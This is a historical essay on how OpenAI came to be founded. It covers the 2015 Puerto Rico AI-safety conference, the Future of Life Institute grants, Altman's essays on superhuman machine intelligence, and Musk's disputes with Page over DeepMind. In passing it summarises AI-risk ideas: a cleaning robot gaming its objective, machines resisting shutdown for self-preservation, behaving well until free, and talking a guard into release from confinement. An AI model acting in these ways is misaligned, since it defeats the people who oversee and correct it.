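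The letter's mild wording attracted people who disagreed with Bostrom and Musk. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the page with the letter's text, lists LeCun and Etzioni among the prominent signatories. Signing was consistent with their views, since one can want reliable software without expecting it to take over the world. A signature is therefore very weak evidence that the signer feared losing control of AI. Musk, DeepMind's founders, and Sutskever also signed, but Sutskever's signature shows little more than that he thought safety research was worthwhile.

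### What the research priorities covered

A longer document accompanied the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote it with input from the participants and published it as an article, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig, and Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute.

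The article's short-term agenda ranged from unemployment and privacy to autonomous weapons. It divided computer science research on making AI robust into four parts. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means ensuring that those requirements are the right ones. Security means protecting the system against intruders. Control means that people can still correct a system after it starts running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

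Validity is the least familiar of these, and the article illustrates it with a robot vacuum cleaner. If the robot is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. This satisfies the requirement, but the owner should have asked for a clean floor instead.

The long-term agenda applied the same four headings to machines that might surpass people at most mental tasks. Because of the intermediate goals Bostrom had listed, such as staying in existence, Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist attempts to shut them down or change them. They did not claim that superhuman machines were likely, but they thought a modest amount of research was justified for the same reason that people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

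This agenda discusses superintelligence only at the end, where the article quotes Selman's panel of 2008–09. The panel had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still favoured more research. Russell and colleagues also complained that people had called their agenda "anti-AI". They vigorously rejected the label, with good reason, because many of the people they needed to persuade were AI researchers.

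The article's economic section covers jobs, wages and inequality, but does not consider what would happen if one company controlled the most powerful AI. The founders' concern about Google having such control therefore did not come from this article. Russell and colleagues wanted computer scientists, lawyers and economists to study new questions in the institutions where they already worked. They did not propose slowing AI down or building it in a different kind of organisation.

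### Musk's $10 million

Musk announced his donation at the end of the conference, and the institute made it public on 15 January. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduced the announcement, in which Musk said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. By this account, the signatures persuaded him, which would make the conference a cause of the gift. *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money), attributed the gift partly to Bostrom's book, though without quoting Musk, and both the book and the conference could have influenced him.

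The institute opened applications on 22 January (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*). It offered $6 million in the first round, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $500,000, and only for research that was explicitly not about "making AI more capable". That condition would have excluded most of what OpenAI later set out to do. Applicants could propose, for instance, ways to make a learning system easier to interpret or make it fail gracefully. The institute gave priority to work that would keep AI beneficial even if its abilities grew far beyond their 2015 level.

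Nearly 300 applicants sent proposals, and $6 million could not pay for all the good ones. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project that GiveWell ran with the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000. Musk had required the institute to spend his $6 million at $2 million a year for three years. Without the extra money, the institute could not have used the whole sum if any of the winning projects lasted only one or two years. Howie Lempel, who had been in San Juan for GiveWell, reviewed the first proposals with help from Amodei, another reader of Altman's drafts.

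On 1 July the institute announced the 37 winning teams. They would share about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each, for up to three years. Russell, Christiano and Owain Evans, a doctoral student at MIT, each led a project on how AI systems could learn what people value. Benja Fallenstein of the Berkeley institute would work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests, and Heather Roff on keeping AI weapons under human control. All five had been at the conference. Katja Grace, another participant, got $49,310, which she expected to pay for one part-time researcher for a year (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

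The largest beneficiaries were also existing groups. Bostrom's institute and CSER were to share £1 million, and the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that this would make Bostrom's institute the world's largest working on smarter-than-human AI and its long-term prospects. The grants matched his slide about research infrastructure quite closely.

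Open Philanthropy was pleased with the quality of the winners but noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented. The institute had told finalists that they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason. If so, the programme was too small to attract enough of the researchers who were advancing AI. A founder could have used this to argue for a laboratory with much more money, though nobody is on record as having done so.

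Tegmark told reporters that day that the power of the technology was in a race with the wisdom with which people manage it. Until then, he said in the interview that Malay Mail (2015) carried, all the investment had gone into making the systems more intelligent. A week earlier, his largest donor had agreed to Altman's plan for a laboratory that would build more intelligent systems, with safety as one of its requirements.

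### What the participants thought had changed

In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, as quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, Tegmark said he wanted the conference to move the conversation "from worrying to working". Researchers had been bickering about how worried to be, and he wanted them to agree instead on projects they could start at once. That is why the letter was mild enough for people to sign without settling the argument. He called finding the money the "ultimate moonshot triumph" and described Musk's announcement as the climax of the meeting.

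Others who were involved judged the conference by the same standard. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), CSER's executive director, who attended, gave the set of research priorities as its result. Conn, writing for the institute at the end of the year, went further and said that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand. All these people had an interest in the meeting's success, and Selman's talk suggests that its effect was more modest, because many researchers had already become less dismissive as their machines got better. The conference gave them a respectable document to sign and provided funding for a few dozen of them.

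None of these accounts describes a new AI laboratory as a goal or result of the meeting. Tegmark mentions OpenAI in *Life 3.0*, but he lists it with DeepMind, Google and IBM as a place where AI safety research advanced in the two years after the meeting.

People from the conference kept meeting at later events. On 29 June the institute held a session at Google, where Bostrom argued, according to HuffPost's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015*, that people tend to think either that AI will need no special effort or that no effort could control it. He asked them to consider that the problem might be difficult but solvable. That evening the institute gave a dinner in San Francisco to interest the media in its work. The four speakers were Sutskever, Russell, Tallinn and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. Sutskever was thus willing to speak for AI safety while he still worked for Google, which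 makes it less likely that he took it up to suit his new employers.

Musk and Hassabis signed the institute's next open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. In July, Musk joined Bostrom, Russell and Nate Soares of the Berkeley institute on a panel at an effective altruism conference at Google's headquarters.

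## Altman's 2015 essays on machine intelligence

Altman did not attend the Puerto Rico conference, but seven weeks later he published a blog post about the same danger, "Machine intelligence, part 1". The *Complaint* (2024) in Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in a California state court, dates the post to 25 February 2015. Altman told readers to expect part 2 "tomorrow", but the *Complaint* dates it to early March.

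Altman had intended to write only the second post, about what to do. When he showed drafts to a few people, he realised that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid. So he had taken the danger for granted and was mainly interested in regulation.

Altman had sounded less alarmed a year earlier. In the *Complaint*, Musk's lawyers quote posts from 2014 in which Altman wrote that AGI would be "the biggest development in technology ever" and that the good companies working on it were "very secretive". The lawyers present these remarks as signs that Altman shared Musk's concerns, but neither remark expresses fear. If the quotations are representative, Altman became alarmed in the year or so before the first essay. Bostrom's book came out during that time, but Musk also issued his warnings then.

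### Why Altman thought people should be afraid

Altman began by calling superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought that an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone, and that people already feared one.

The core argument in Altman's essays is Bostrom's, that an indifferent machine might take the resources people need. Altman compared this to hand washing, since people bear the bacteria no ill will but don't want them to get in the way.

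Altman's argument about self-preservation differed slightly from Bostrom's. Altman wrote that most AI programs have a "fitness function", something they try to optimise, and he expected that someone would eventually tell a program to "survive and reproduce". Bostrom's argument does not depend on anyone giving such a reckless instruction. But Altman added that survival would probably be a useful subgoal for many other fitness functions, which is a large part of the instrumental convergence thesis. He also wrote that programs often satisfy their fitness functions in ways nobody predicted, which he said he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory. Bostrom's paperclip factory illustrates the same problem.

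Altman left out the treacherous turn, Bostrom's argument that a clever machine would behave well until it was free. A reader of part 1 could therefore reasonably conclude that careful testing would catch most of these problems.

The evolutionary part of the essay is more Altman's own. If humans were no longer the fittest species, he wrote, "we may go away", and in some sense this would be "the system working as designed". He still wanted to fight it, "as a human programmed to survive and reproduce". His reason was loyalty to his own species, and he did not argue that the world is better with people in it. That loyalty was qualified, because in part 2 he included people uploading themselves into computers, or SMI being a "descendent of humanity", among the possible good outcomes. Seeing a machine successor as a possible good outcome gave him less reason to oppose building one.

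The weakest passage is about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations in such a large universe. One of Altman's favourite explanations was that living things always eventually create machines, which wipe them out and then "for some reason" make themselves undetectable. But a machine that takes over resources for its own goals, as in his main argument, should be easier to spot from a distance than the civilisation it replaced.

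Altman then turned to speed. He called progress in machine intelligence a "double exponential function", because computing power and human-written programs were improving exponentially and self-improving software would also improve itself exponentially. This doesn't follow from those two trends alone. If they simply multiply, the result is an ordinary exponential with a higher growth rate:

e^(at) × e^(bt) = e^((a+b)t)

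A double exponential requires the growth rate itself to grow exponentially. That would happen if, for example, software improved itself at a rate proportional to the available computing power, so that dI/dt = k·e^(at)·I. Altman may have meant something like this, but he did not say how the two trends would combine. He also had no equivalent of Bostrom's recalcitrance, so his version doesn't allow for improvements becoming harder to find. He concluded more cautiously that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", or might be so gradual that people would barely notice.

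Altman admitted that the previous 40 years had brought little progress on the parts that seemed very hard, such as learning and creativity. Searching through possibilities with a lot of computing power had simply worked better than expected. But he suspected that human intelligence might itself come from "a small number of algorithms operating with a lot of compute power". His undergraduate adviser had been excited about AI again because brain research made it seem possible that there was only one algorithm to find. So researchers might be completely off track, or they might be "one algorithm away".

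This idea probably matters more for OpenAI than anything Altman took from Bostrom. If only one or two discoveries are missing, a small group of exceptional researchers with enough computers might make them, and backing small groups of exceptional people was Altman's job. The idea is also frightening, because any other small group might make the same discoveries.

In a footnote to part 2, Altman suggested how readers could make their own forecast. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and an average neuron fires five times a second. That makes about 500 trillion signals a second. The largest supercomputer of 2015 could do more than 30,000 trillion arithmetic operations a second. By this very rough count, computers were fast enough and lacked only the right algorithm, unless simulating one signal takes a great many operations. Altman was impressed by programs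 that captioned photographs or learned video games from the screen alone. He thought unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data that nobody has labelled, was a weaker point.

### What Altman wanted governments to do

Altman generally thought that governments regulated technology too much, but he wanted every government to regulate SMI because humanity's survival was at stake. As a precedent for secrecy, he mentioned SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers that the United States had classified. He thought the work would need a new American agency because the government had "broken all trust with the tech community", presumably by spying on tech companies' users.

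The first of Altman's five proposals was monitoring. Regulators would look around the world for groups that were training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how.

He also wanted safeguards during development. Past a certain point, developers might have to use only airgapped computers, which have no network connection. A person might have to approve each round of self-improvement, and outsiders might have to review parts of the code. Altman doubted that these measures would prevent anything except accidental errors, because "humans will always be the weak link". He referred to the AI-in-a-box thought experiments, in which a confined machine tries to talk its guard into letting it out. Yudkowsky had made these well known by playing the machine himself.

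Altman wrote that such safeguards, if possible at all, would need a huge amount of research, "almost entirely separate" from the work then under way to make AI systems function. This complicates the idea that fear led him to OpenAI. Defenders of laboratories that do both kinds of work usually argue that safety researchers have to study the most advanced systems. In March 2015 Altman did not seem to think so, at least about the systems of the day, and someone who agreed with him could have paid for the safety research without building AI systems.

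The third proposal was a set of rules for the first SMI. It must not harm humanity, directly or indirectly. It should detect any other SMI under development but do nothing about it, and otherwise have no effect on the world. These rules would bar it from disabling its competitors, which Bostrom had worried the first superintelligence would do, but they would also bar it from curing a disease. If it detected a dangerous rival, people would have to deal with the rival themselves. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement any of this.

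His fourth proposal was "lots of funding" for research and development by groups that complied with the rules, "especially for groups doing safety research". Safety research was a priority but not a requirement, so compliant groups building AI could also receive money. The Future of Life Institute had just excluded such work from its grants. Finally, Altman wanted a long-term plan for living happily alongside SMI, perhaps through a merger of people and machines, but he thought this could wait.

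He expected the rules to work mainly through financing, since most investors and large companies do not want to break major laws. This would do little to stop a foreign government or a lone inventor. Altman thought a lone inventor was less likely to succeed than "a group of very smart people with a lot of resources", probably with some American involvement. He also thought American companies were so far ahead that they would keep their lead under a little regulation.

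### Good guys and bad guys

Altman wrote that in an ideal world, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the ...". Bostrom's similar-sounding principle of differential technological development called for slowing down dangerous technologies, whoever was working on them. A well-meaning team that makes AI more capable before anyone can control it is adding to the danger by Bostrom's standard, but a government might be right to help that team by Altman's.

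Altman did not say who the good guys were or who would decide. His funding proposal suggests they would be groups that obey the rules and work on safety. DeepMind might have qualified, since its founders had signed the January letter and Altman did not criticise them or Google in either essay. A new laboratory could easily be designed to qualify. When Altman first emailed Musk about an AI project, less than three months later, he promised to comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it.

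In the same sentence he wrote that what happened with the first SMI would be "very important". If it matters so much who builds the first SMI, and the good guys ought to go faster, it is a short step to wanting the good guys to build it first. Altman had not publicly taken that step in March. Neither post proposes a new laboratory, and he expected governments to have more resources than any private company once they took SMI seriously.

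### Who read the drafts

At the end of part 2, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of both posts, "especially Dario" Amodei. Amodei, a machine learning researcher, later joined OpenAI and then co-founded its competitor Anthropic. Muehlhauser, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, also worked on AI risk. The other readers were Matt Bush; Patrick Collison, who ran Stripe, which Brockman was about to leave; and Altman's Y Combinator colleagues Geoff Ralston and Paul Buchheit.

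The list is good evidence that Altman had consulted people who knew the arguments well, rather than just picking up Musk's warnings from the news, but it shows little about what any of them contributed. The only change he attributed to his readers was the addition of part 1, and he did not say which of them had asked for it. "Especially Dario" suggests that Amodei helped the most, but his help could have been correcting the footnote on neural networks or rethinking the whole argument.

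Bostrom, Musk and Tim Urban might all have influenced the essays. Altman recommended Bostrom's book but did not list him among the people he thanked for reading drafts. He did not mention Musk or Urban. Urban's popular essays on superintelligence had appeared on the blog Wait But Why in January.

### The open letter on regulation

Altman soon tried to do something about regulation. According to the *Complaint*, he asked Musk in March whether he would help draft an open letter to the US government about AI, and the two began approaching influential people to sign it. In April Hassabis wrote to Musk that several people had told him about a letter asking the president to regulate AI. Musk replied that good regulation might "accelerate AI in the long term", because without it an AI might cause great harm and lead to a ban on research. This was a tactful argument to make to the head of DeepMind,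 and may not have been Musk's main reason for wanting regulation.

Musk's lawyers also alleged that the letter came out on 28 October 2015 and that more than 11,000 people signed it, including Musk, Stephen Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They had almost certainly confused it with the letter from Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute's page for that letter has the same October date, 11,251 signatures and the same three names. But the institute had released the Puerto Rico letter on 11 January, the date of its notice *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), two months before Altman approached Musk. That letter also calls for research rather than regulation.

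Musk's lawyers Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen repeated the mistaken October date that August in a new federal *Complaint* (2024). Their *First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed in November, kept the story of the letter but dropped the claim that anyone had published it.

The real letter was still unpublished on 24 June 2015, when Altman emailed Musk his plan for the laboratory. In the email, now in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, he proposed to wait for the laboratory "to get going" and then release the letter himself, with a message that he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He was happy to leave Musk's name off. He suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out, which suggests that some had been reluctant to sign. Musk agreed to the whole plan.

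In *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, her guide to the trial exhibits for The Verge, Field took this to mean that the laboratory was going to write a letter, but according to Musk the drafting had begun in March. The history of the founding in OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk (OpenAI, 2025) starts with Altman's proposal of May 2015 and omits the letter. No published version has surfaced, so Altman very probably never released it.

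Musk said in 2023 that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama to argue for AI regulation (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'*). His lawyers date the meeting to 2015 and say that regulation never came.

### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He wrote that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in it, had helped DeepMind get funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai" (tweet reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

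Yudkowsky had spent years warning that AGI could kill everyone, and said he had cried when OpenAI was founded. Altman may have been trolling him, a reading that appears in *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023). Altman also made the remark eight years after the founding, and did not explain how Yudkowsky had influenced the decision.

It may still be partly true. In 2015 Altman used the AI-in-a-box experiments and showed his drafts to the head of the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) independently supports the claim about DeepMind. It describes how Yudkowsky helped connect DeepMind with Thiel, a technology investor, and how Thiel later talked with Altman about DeepMind's progress. If that was the route, Yudkowsky influenced OpenAI mostly by helping to create its main rival. "Critical" is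 probably too strong for either kind of influence.

### Whether the essays served Altman's ambitions

In the *First Amended Complaint*, Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman "feigned altruism" to get money and recruits from Musk, and that he was "testing the waters" with the letter. They had reason to describe it this way because they needed to prove fraud. But a milder version of the accusation is plausible. Musk had just given $10 million to the cause, and an investor who wrote seriously about the danger would gain standing with him and with the researchers any AI project would need.

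The essays do not look much like an attempt to please Musk. Altman did not mention him or his donation, and had at first planned to skip the frightening part and write only about regulation. He also asked for outside inspections and a new government agency, which the founders of Y Combinator's companies were unlikely to welcome. If he only wanted to seem worried, he probably had little reason to consult Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser. He probably was worried, and may well have noticed that saying so in public benefited him.

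Sceptics can make a better argument from the letter. In March Altman proposed regulation in response to the danger, but by June he wanted to get the laboratory going first. He may have thought that a request for rules would be taken more seriously if it came from people who were building AI. But once OpenAI opened in December, he no longer had a reason to wait, and there is still no sign that he sent the letter.

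## Musk's quarrel with Larry Page and his fear of DeepMind

Musk had been worried about Google's AI for more than a year when Altman suggested to him in May 2015 that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first. Musk had also invested early in DeepMind, the company he worried about most.

### A warning from Hassabis

Musk seems to have got his fear of superintelligent machines from Hassabis. The two met in 2012 at a conference organised by the investor Peter Thiel's fund. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history that draws on interviews with more than 80 people, reports that Hassabis then arranged a tour of SpaceX and had lunch with Musk in the cafeteria. Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent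 machines did not follow them there and destroy them too, a danger Musk had not considered.

Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, excerpted in Time as *The control key* (2023), adds that Musk sat in silence for almost a minute, then decided that Hassabis might be right. He invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it, breaking his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run.

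The conversation, which took place about two years before Bostrom's book came out, is fairly well established. Hassabis spoke to the Times for its article, and Musk's lawyers gave a similar account in their *Complaint* of February 2024.

A few weeks after the lunch, according to Isaacson, Musk told Page about DeepMind. The two had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often slept at Page's house in Palo Alto. In late-night conversations there, Musk repeatedly raised the dangers of AI, and Page dismissed them. By mentioning DeepMind, Musk may have helped to interest Page in the company he later tried to keep from him, though Metz and colleagues credit a demonstration in which DeepMind's system played old Atari games.

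### Google's purchase of DeepMind

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to stop its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind when researchers became more expensive to hire. Late in 2012 Hinton and two of his students auctioned their services to the large technology companies, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. DeepMind also bid but dropped out early. Hassabis concluded that he had to sell the company.

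According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders set two conditions for a sale. Nobody could use the company's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI. Google bought the company for $650 million. Facebook had offered the founders more money but refused the conditions.

The evidence that Musk tried to stop the sale is weaker. According to the *Complaint*, he learned of Google's plan at the end of 2013, and he and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves. It also says that he told Hassabis in an hour-long call that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry". Isaacson had already published this story, and Musk is the likely source for both versions. Metz and colleagues mention Facebook's rival offer but not Musk's. Musk probably did make the call, but it is unclear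 how close he came to raising the money.

If the story is true, it complicates Musk's later account of himself, because in 2013 he wanted to keep Page from controlling DeepMind by buying it with a friend. He was not yet proposing a nonprofit or suggesting that anyone give the technology away.

Musk's lawyers said the sale alarmed him mostly because of its effect on competition. Google already had a uniquely large collection of data from people's searches, emails and books, but other companies could still compete with it by being cleverer and working harder. The lawyers argued that competition would be nearly impossible if Google had AGI. After the sale, according to the *Complaint*, Musk began holding dinners about how to "counter Google and promote AI safety". He may have been looking for a way to oppose Google well before he heard from Altman.

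### What Musk and Page argued about

Metz and colleagues give the fullest account of the quarrel. They interviewed two guests from the party where they say it happened, Musk's birthday celebration at a resort in Napa Valley, California. After dinner, Musk and Page sat down by a fire pit and began to argue about AI. Page, who has a vocal cord ailment and spoke in a whisper, said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "speciesist", and some of the thirty or so other guests gathered to listen. Many found the argument amusing and took it for the kind of abstruse debate common at Silicon Valley parties.

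Philosophers usually accuse people of speciesism for caring less about animals just because they are not human. Page extended the charge to digital minds. According to an essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Tegmark reported in *Life 3.0* that Page considered digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and thought restraining it would be wrong.

Page's position is more serious than Musk made it sound. If a machine could think and feel as people do, it would be hard to explain why being made of silicon should count against it. According to the *Complaint*, Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human". That is a statement of loyalty, much like Altman's in his first essay, and it does not answer Page's point.

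Page's argument is weaker where he expects the best minds to win. A machine can win a competition for resources just by being good at acquiring them. Bostrom's paperclip maker would do very well, yet it might have no feelings or anything else worth preserving. Page could be right that silicon minds would matter but wrong to expect minds of that kind to win.

Page does not appear to have given his own version of the quarrel in public, and Musk's version has become harsher. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) quotes Musk telling the jury that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied this would be fine as long as AI survived. In the Times account, Page instead talked about people merging with machines.

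There is also evidence that Page cared about human survival. According to Fortune (2023), he said in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity". He probably disagreed with Musk about the machines, not about whether human extinction mattered.

### Whether the quarrel was in 2013 or 2015

Isaacson dates the quarrel to Musk's 2013 birthday party. The *Complaint* gives the same year, but it follows Isaacson's version so closely that it hardly counts as separate evidence. The Times dates the quarrel to Musk's 2015 party. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, also reported that Musk's testimony described a meeting in 2015, so Musk's side has given two dates.

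| Account | Date of the quarrel | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Isaacson, in *The control key* | 2013 | Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley |
| Musk's lawyers, in the *Complaint* | 2013 | Not given |
| Metz and colleagues | July 2015 | First night of Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley |
| Musk's testimony, as reported by Roytburg | 2015 | A meeting with Page |

Musk agreed to Altman's plan for a laboratory on 24 June 2015. His birthday is 28 June, and the Times puts his birthday party in July. If the Times is right, Page insulted Musk after he had agreed to the plan, so the insult cannot be why he agreed, though it might have made him more determined or more generous.

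If the quarrel took place in 2013, it could help explain why Musk tried to buy DeepMind that winter. But in that case it did not end the friendship, and Musk waited about two years before agreeing to start a laboratory. Page was still praising Musk in public in 2014, and as late as 2016 Fortune included the pair in a list of business leaders who were best friends.

Musk has also given more than one account of how the friendship ended. He called the insult "the last straw", and Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. But PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a September 2025 deposition in which Musk said that Page ended the friendship because Musk had recruited Sutskever from Google. Musk repeated this at the trial. Sutskever did not finally commit to OpenAI until December 2015, so if Musk's sworn version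 is right, the end of the friendship was a result of OpenAI's founding rather than a reason for it.

The simplest explanation for the conflicting dates is that Musk and Page had the same argument several times. Isaacson describes repeated conversations, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that Musk testified he saw the need for a nonprofit after "conversations" with Page. Over ten years, Musk could easily have merged two parties in the same valley into one memory. If so, Page's attitude probably contributed to Musk's decision, but no single insult caused it.

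### What Musk told the jury

In April 2026, Musk testified that OpenAI existed because of the insult. He then said he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and had decided it was "an open-source nonprofit". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reported his explanation that Google then had all the money, computers and talent in AI, and that there was "no counterbalance".

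Musk's argument changed during these events. Page had supposedly dismissed the danger that humans would lose control of AI and that it might kill everyone, but an open-source nonprofit is a remedy for a different danger, that a few people or companies would control AI.

The story appeared in Isaacson's book about five months before Musk first sued, so he did not invent it for the trial. But he was already running a competitor, xAI, which he had launched in 2023. He also told the jury that he "came up with the idea" for OpenAI, although in the surviving emails Altman suggests the project to him.

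William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, told the jurors that Musk had ultimately cared about winning the AI race with Google. He also questioned Musk's account of warning President Obama about AI at a 2015 meeting. Axios reported that Savitt asked whether anyone except Musk had ever said the meeting was about AI safety.

It was a fair question, but Musk's account is plausible. He had told the story before he sued, and in the spring of 2015 he and Altman were seeking signatures for their letter on regulation, so it would have been odd for him not to mention the subject to the president. Regulation would also have applied to Tesla's AI and to any laboratory he started, so his lobbying for it suggests he was not just trying to beat Google.

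### "Extreme mental stress"

Musk's private emails from early 2016 show how he felt about DeepMind soon after OpenAI launched. On 27 January DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at Go, an ancient board game with too many positions for a computer to search exhaustively. Metz reported in 2018 that even leading researchers had expected this to take another decade. LeCun had called it unlikely only two weeks before the announcement.

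On 19 February, in an exchange that OpenAI later published, Musk wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" was growing every year. He thought it would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, but might not pass 50 per cent. He was surprised that researchers were taking so long to get machines to handle concepts, which did not sound "super hard" to him. Sutskever replied that solving concepts would not by itself produce AI. Musk wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that talented people elsewhere would notice.

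Three days later Musk answered a question from Brockman about salaries. He told Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best people, or they would "get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Musk did not explain that phrase. He may have had in mind Hassabis's hope of managing the risks of AI by bringing the best developers together in one team. A LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, describes this hope, which people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. Altman had used the same comparison when he first suggested an AI project to Musk. A single team would have no competitor to race, but whoever ran it might gain enormous power.

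Page held almost the opposite view from Hassabis, who wanted AI developers not to compete. Page looked forward to competition among many kinds of intelligence. Musk could consistently object to both views, but his disagreements with the two men were separate, even though both worked for the same company.

Hassabis seems to have bothered Musk more as time went on. According to The Verge's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, Brockman testified that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Brockman was a defendant, but his description of Musk as "fixated" on Hassabis matches the emails. The *Complaint* repeats a report that one investor said after meeting Hassabis that the best thing he could have done for the human race was to shoot Hassabis on the spot. The investor was presumably joking, but DeepMind frightened others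 besides Musk.

### Loss of control, concentration and rivalry

Musk's earliest recorded remarks about Google are about losing control of machines. *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk*, an extract from Vance's 2015 biography, describes a dinner at which Musk said he was kept awake by the thought that Page might be building robots capable of destroying mankind. Musk considered Page a close friend who meant well, but saw his good nature as part of the problem because it led him to assume that machines would always obey. "He could produce something evil by accident," Musk said. The dinner took place before Vance had Musk's cooperation for the book, and therefore before Musk had OpenAI to defend.

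If Musk did say that Page should not control the future of AI, he may have meant that Page was too careless and that a more careful owner would be enough. He may instead have meant that nobody should have so much power, in which case buying DeepMind himself would not have solved the problem. His attempt to buy it suggests that he did not yet hold the second view, or did not apply it to himself.

By the spring of 2016, Musk's main stated concern was the concentration of power over AI. In an email of 27 April answering a journalist's question, he wrote that people should approach AI with caution and make sure that its power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." The email is better evidence of his motives than his testimony, since he wrote it only four months after the launch. It does not mention Page or the insult.

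Musk's emails from February 2016 sound much more like those of a businessman facing a strong competitor. He wrote about hiring, urgency and impressive results, and he proposed no safety measures in the passages about DeepMind. Later that year he told Brockman and Sutskever that DeepMind was playing in the Super Bowl while OpenAI was in the "Puppy Bowl", a television show in which puppies play with toys.

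Some of this rivalry follows from Musk's argument about concentration of power. A laboratory far behind Google could not limit Google's power, so even a founder with no interest in winning would have wanted OpenAI to catch up. But Musk had also lost DeepMind to Page, and he was not used to losing. By 2017 his co-founders worried that he might himself create the "AGI dictatorship" he feared from Hassabis.

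Musk cared about AI because he feared that people would lose control of it. His distrust of Google better explains why he wanted another laboratory, and was probably his main reason for joining Altman. It is much harder to tell how much of his objection was to anyone dominating AI rather than to Page or Hassabis in particular.

### How DeepMind saw Musk

DeepMind's founders could claim to be as worried about AI as Musk was. Hassabis had warned Musk about its dangers, and he and his co-founders had turned down a larger payout from Facebook to get their safety conditions. Suleyman told the Times that he saw no contradiction in building a technology whose dangers worried him, because the goal was to reduce the harms without giving up the benefits. Metz and colleagues write that the founders believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world, and OpenAI's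 founders would soon say something similar about themselves.

The ethics board was meant to reassure people like Musk. While setting it up, Hassabis said that Google needed to be aware of the possible downsides of AI, but added with a laugh, "We're still playing Atari games currently," according to 9to5Google. DeepMind refused to say who was on the board. According to three people familiar with the meeting, the board first met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX.

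Musk and Reid Hoffman both attended. Musk had agreed to Altman's plan seven weeks earlier, and Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, later joined OpenAI's board. According to the passage from Mallaby's book quoted in the *Book review*, Hassabis was angry that the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard "to double-cross him".

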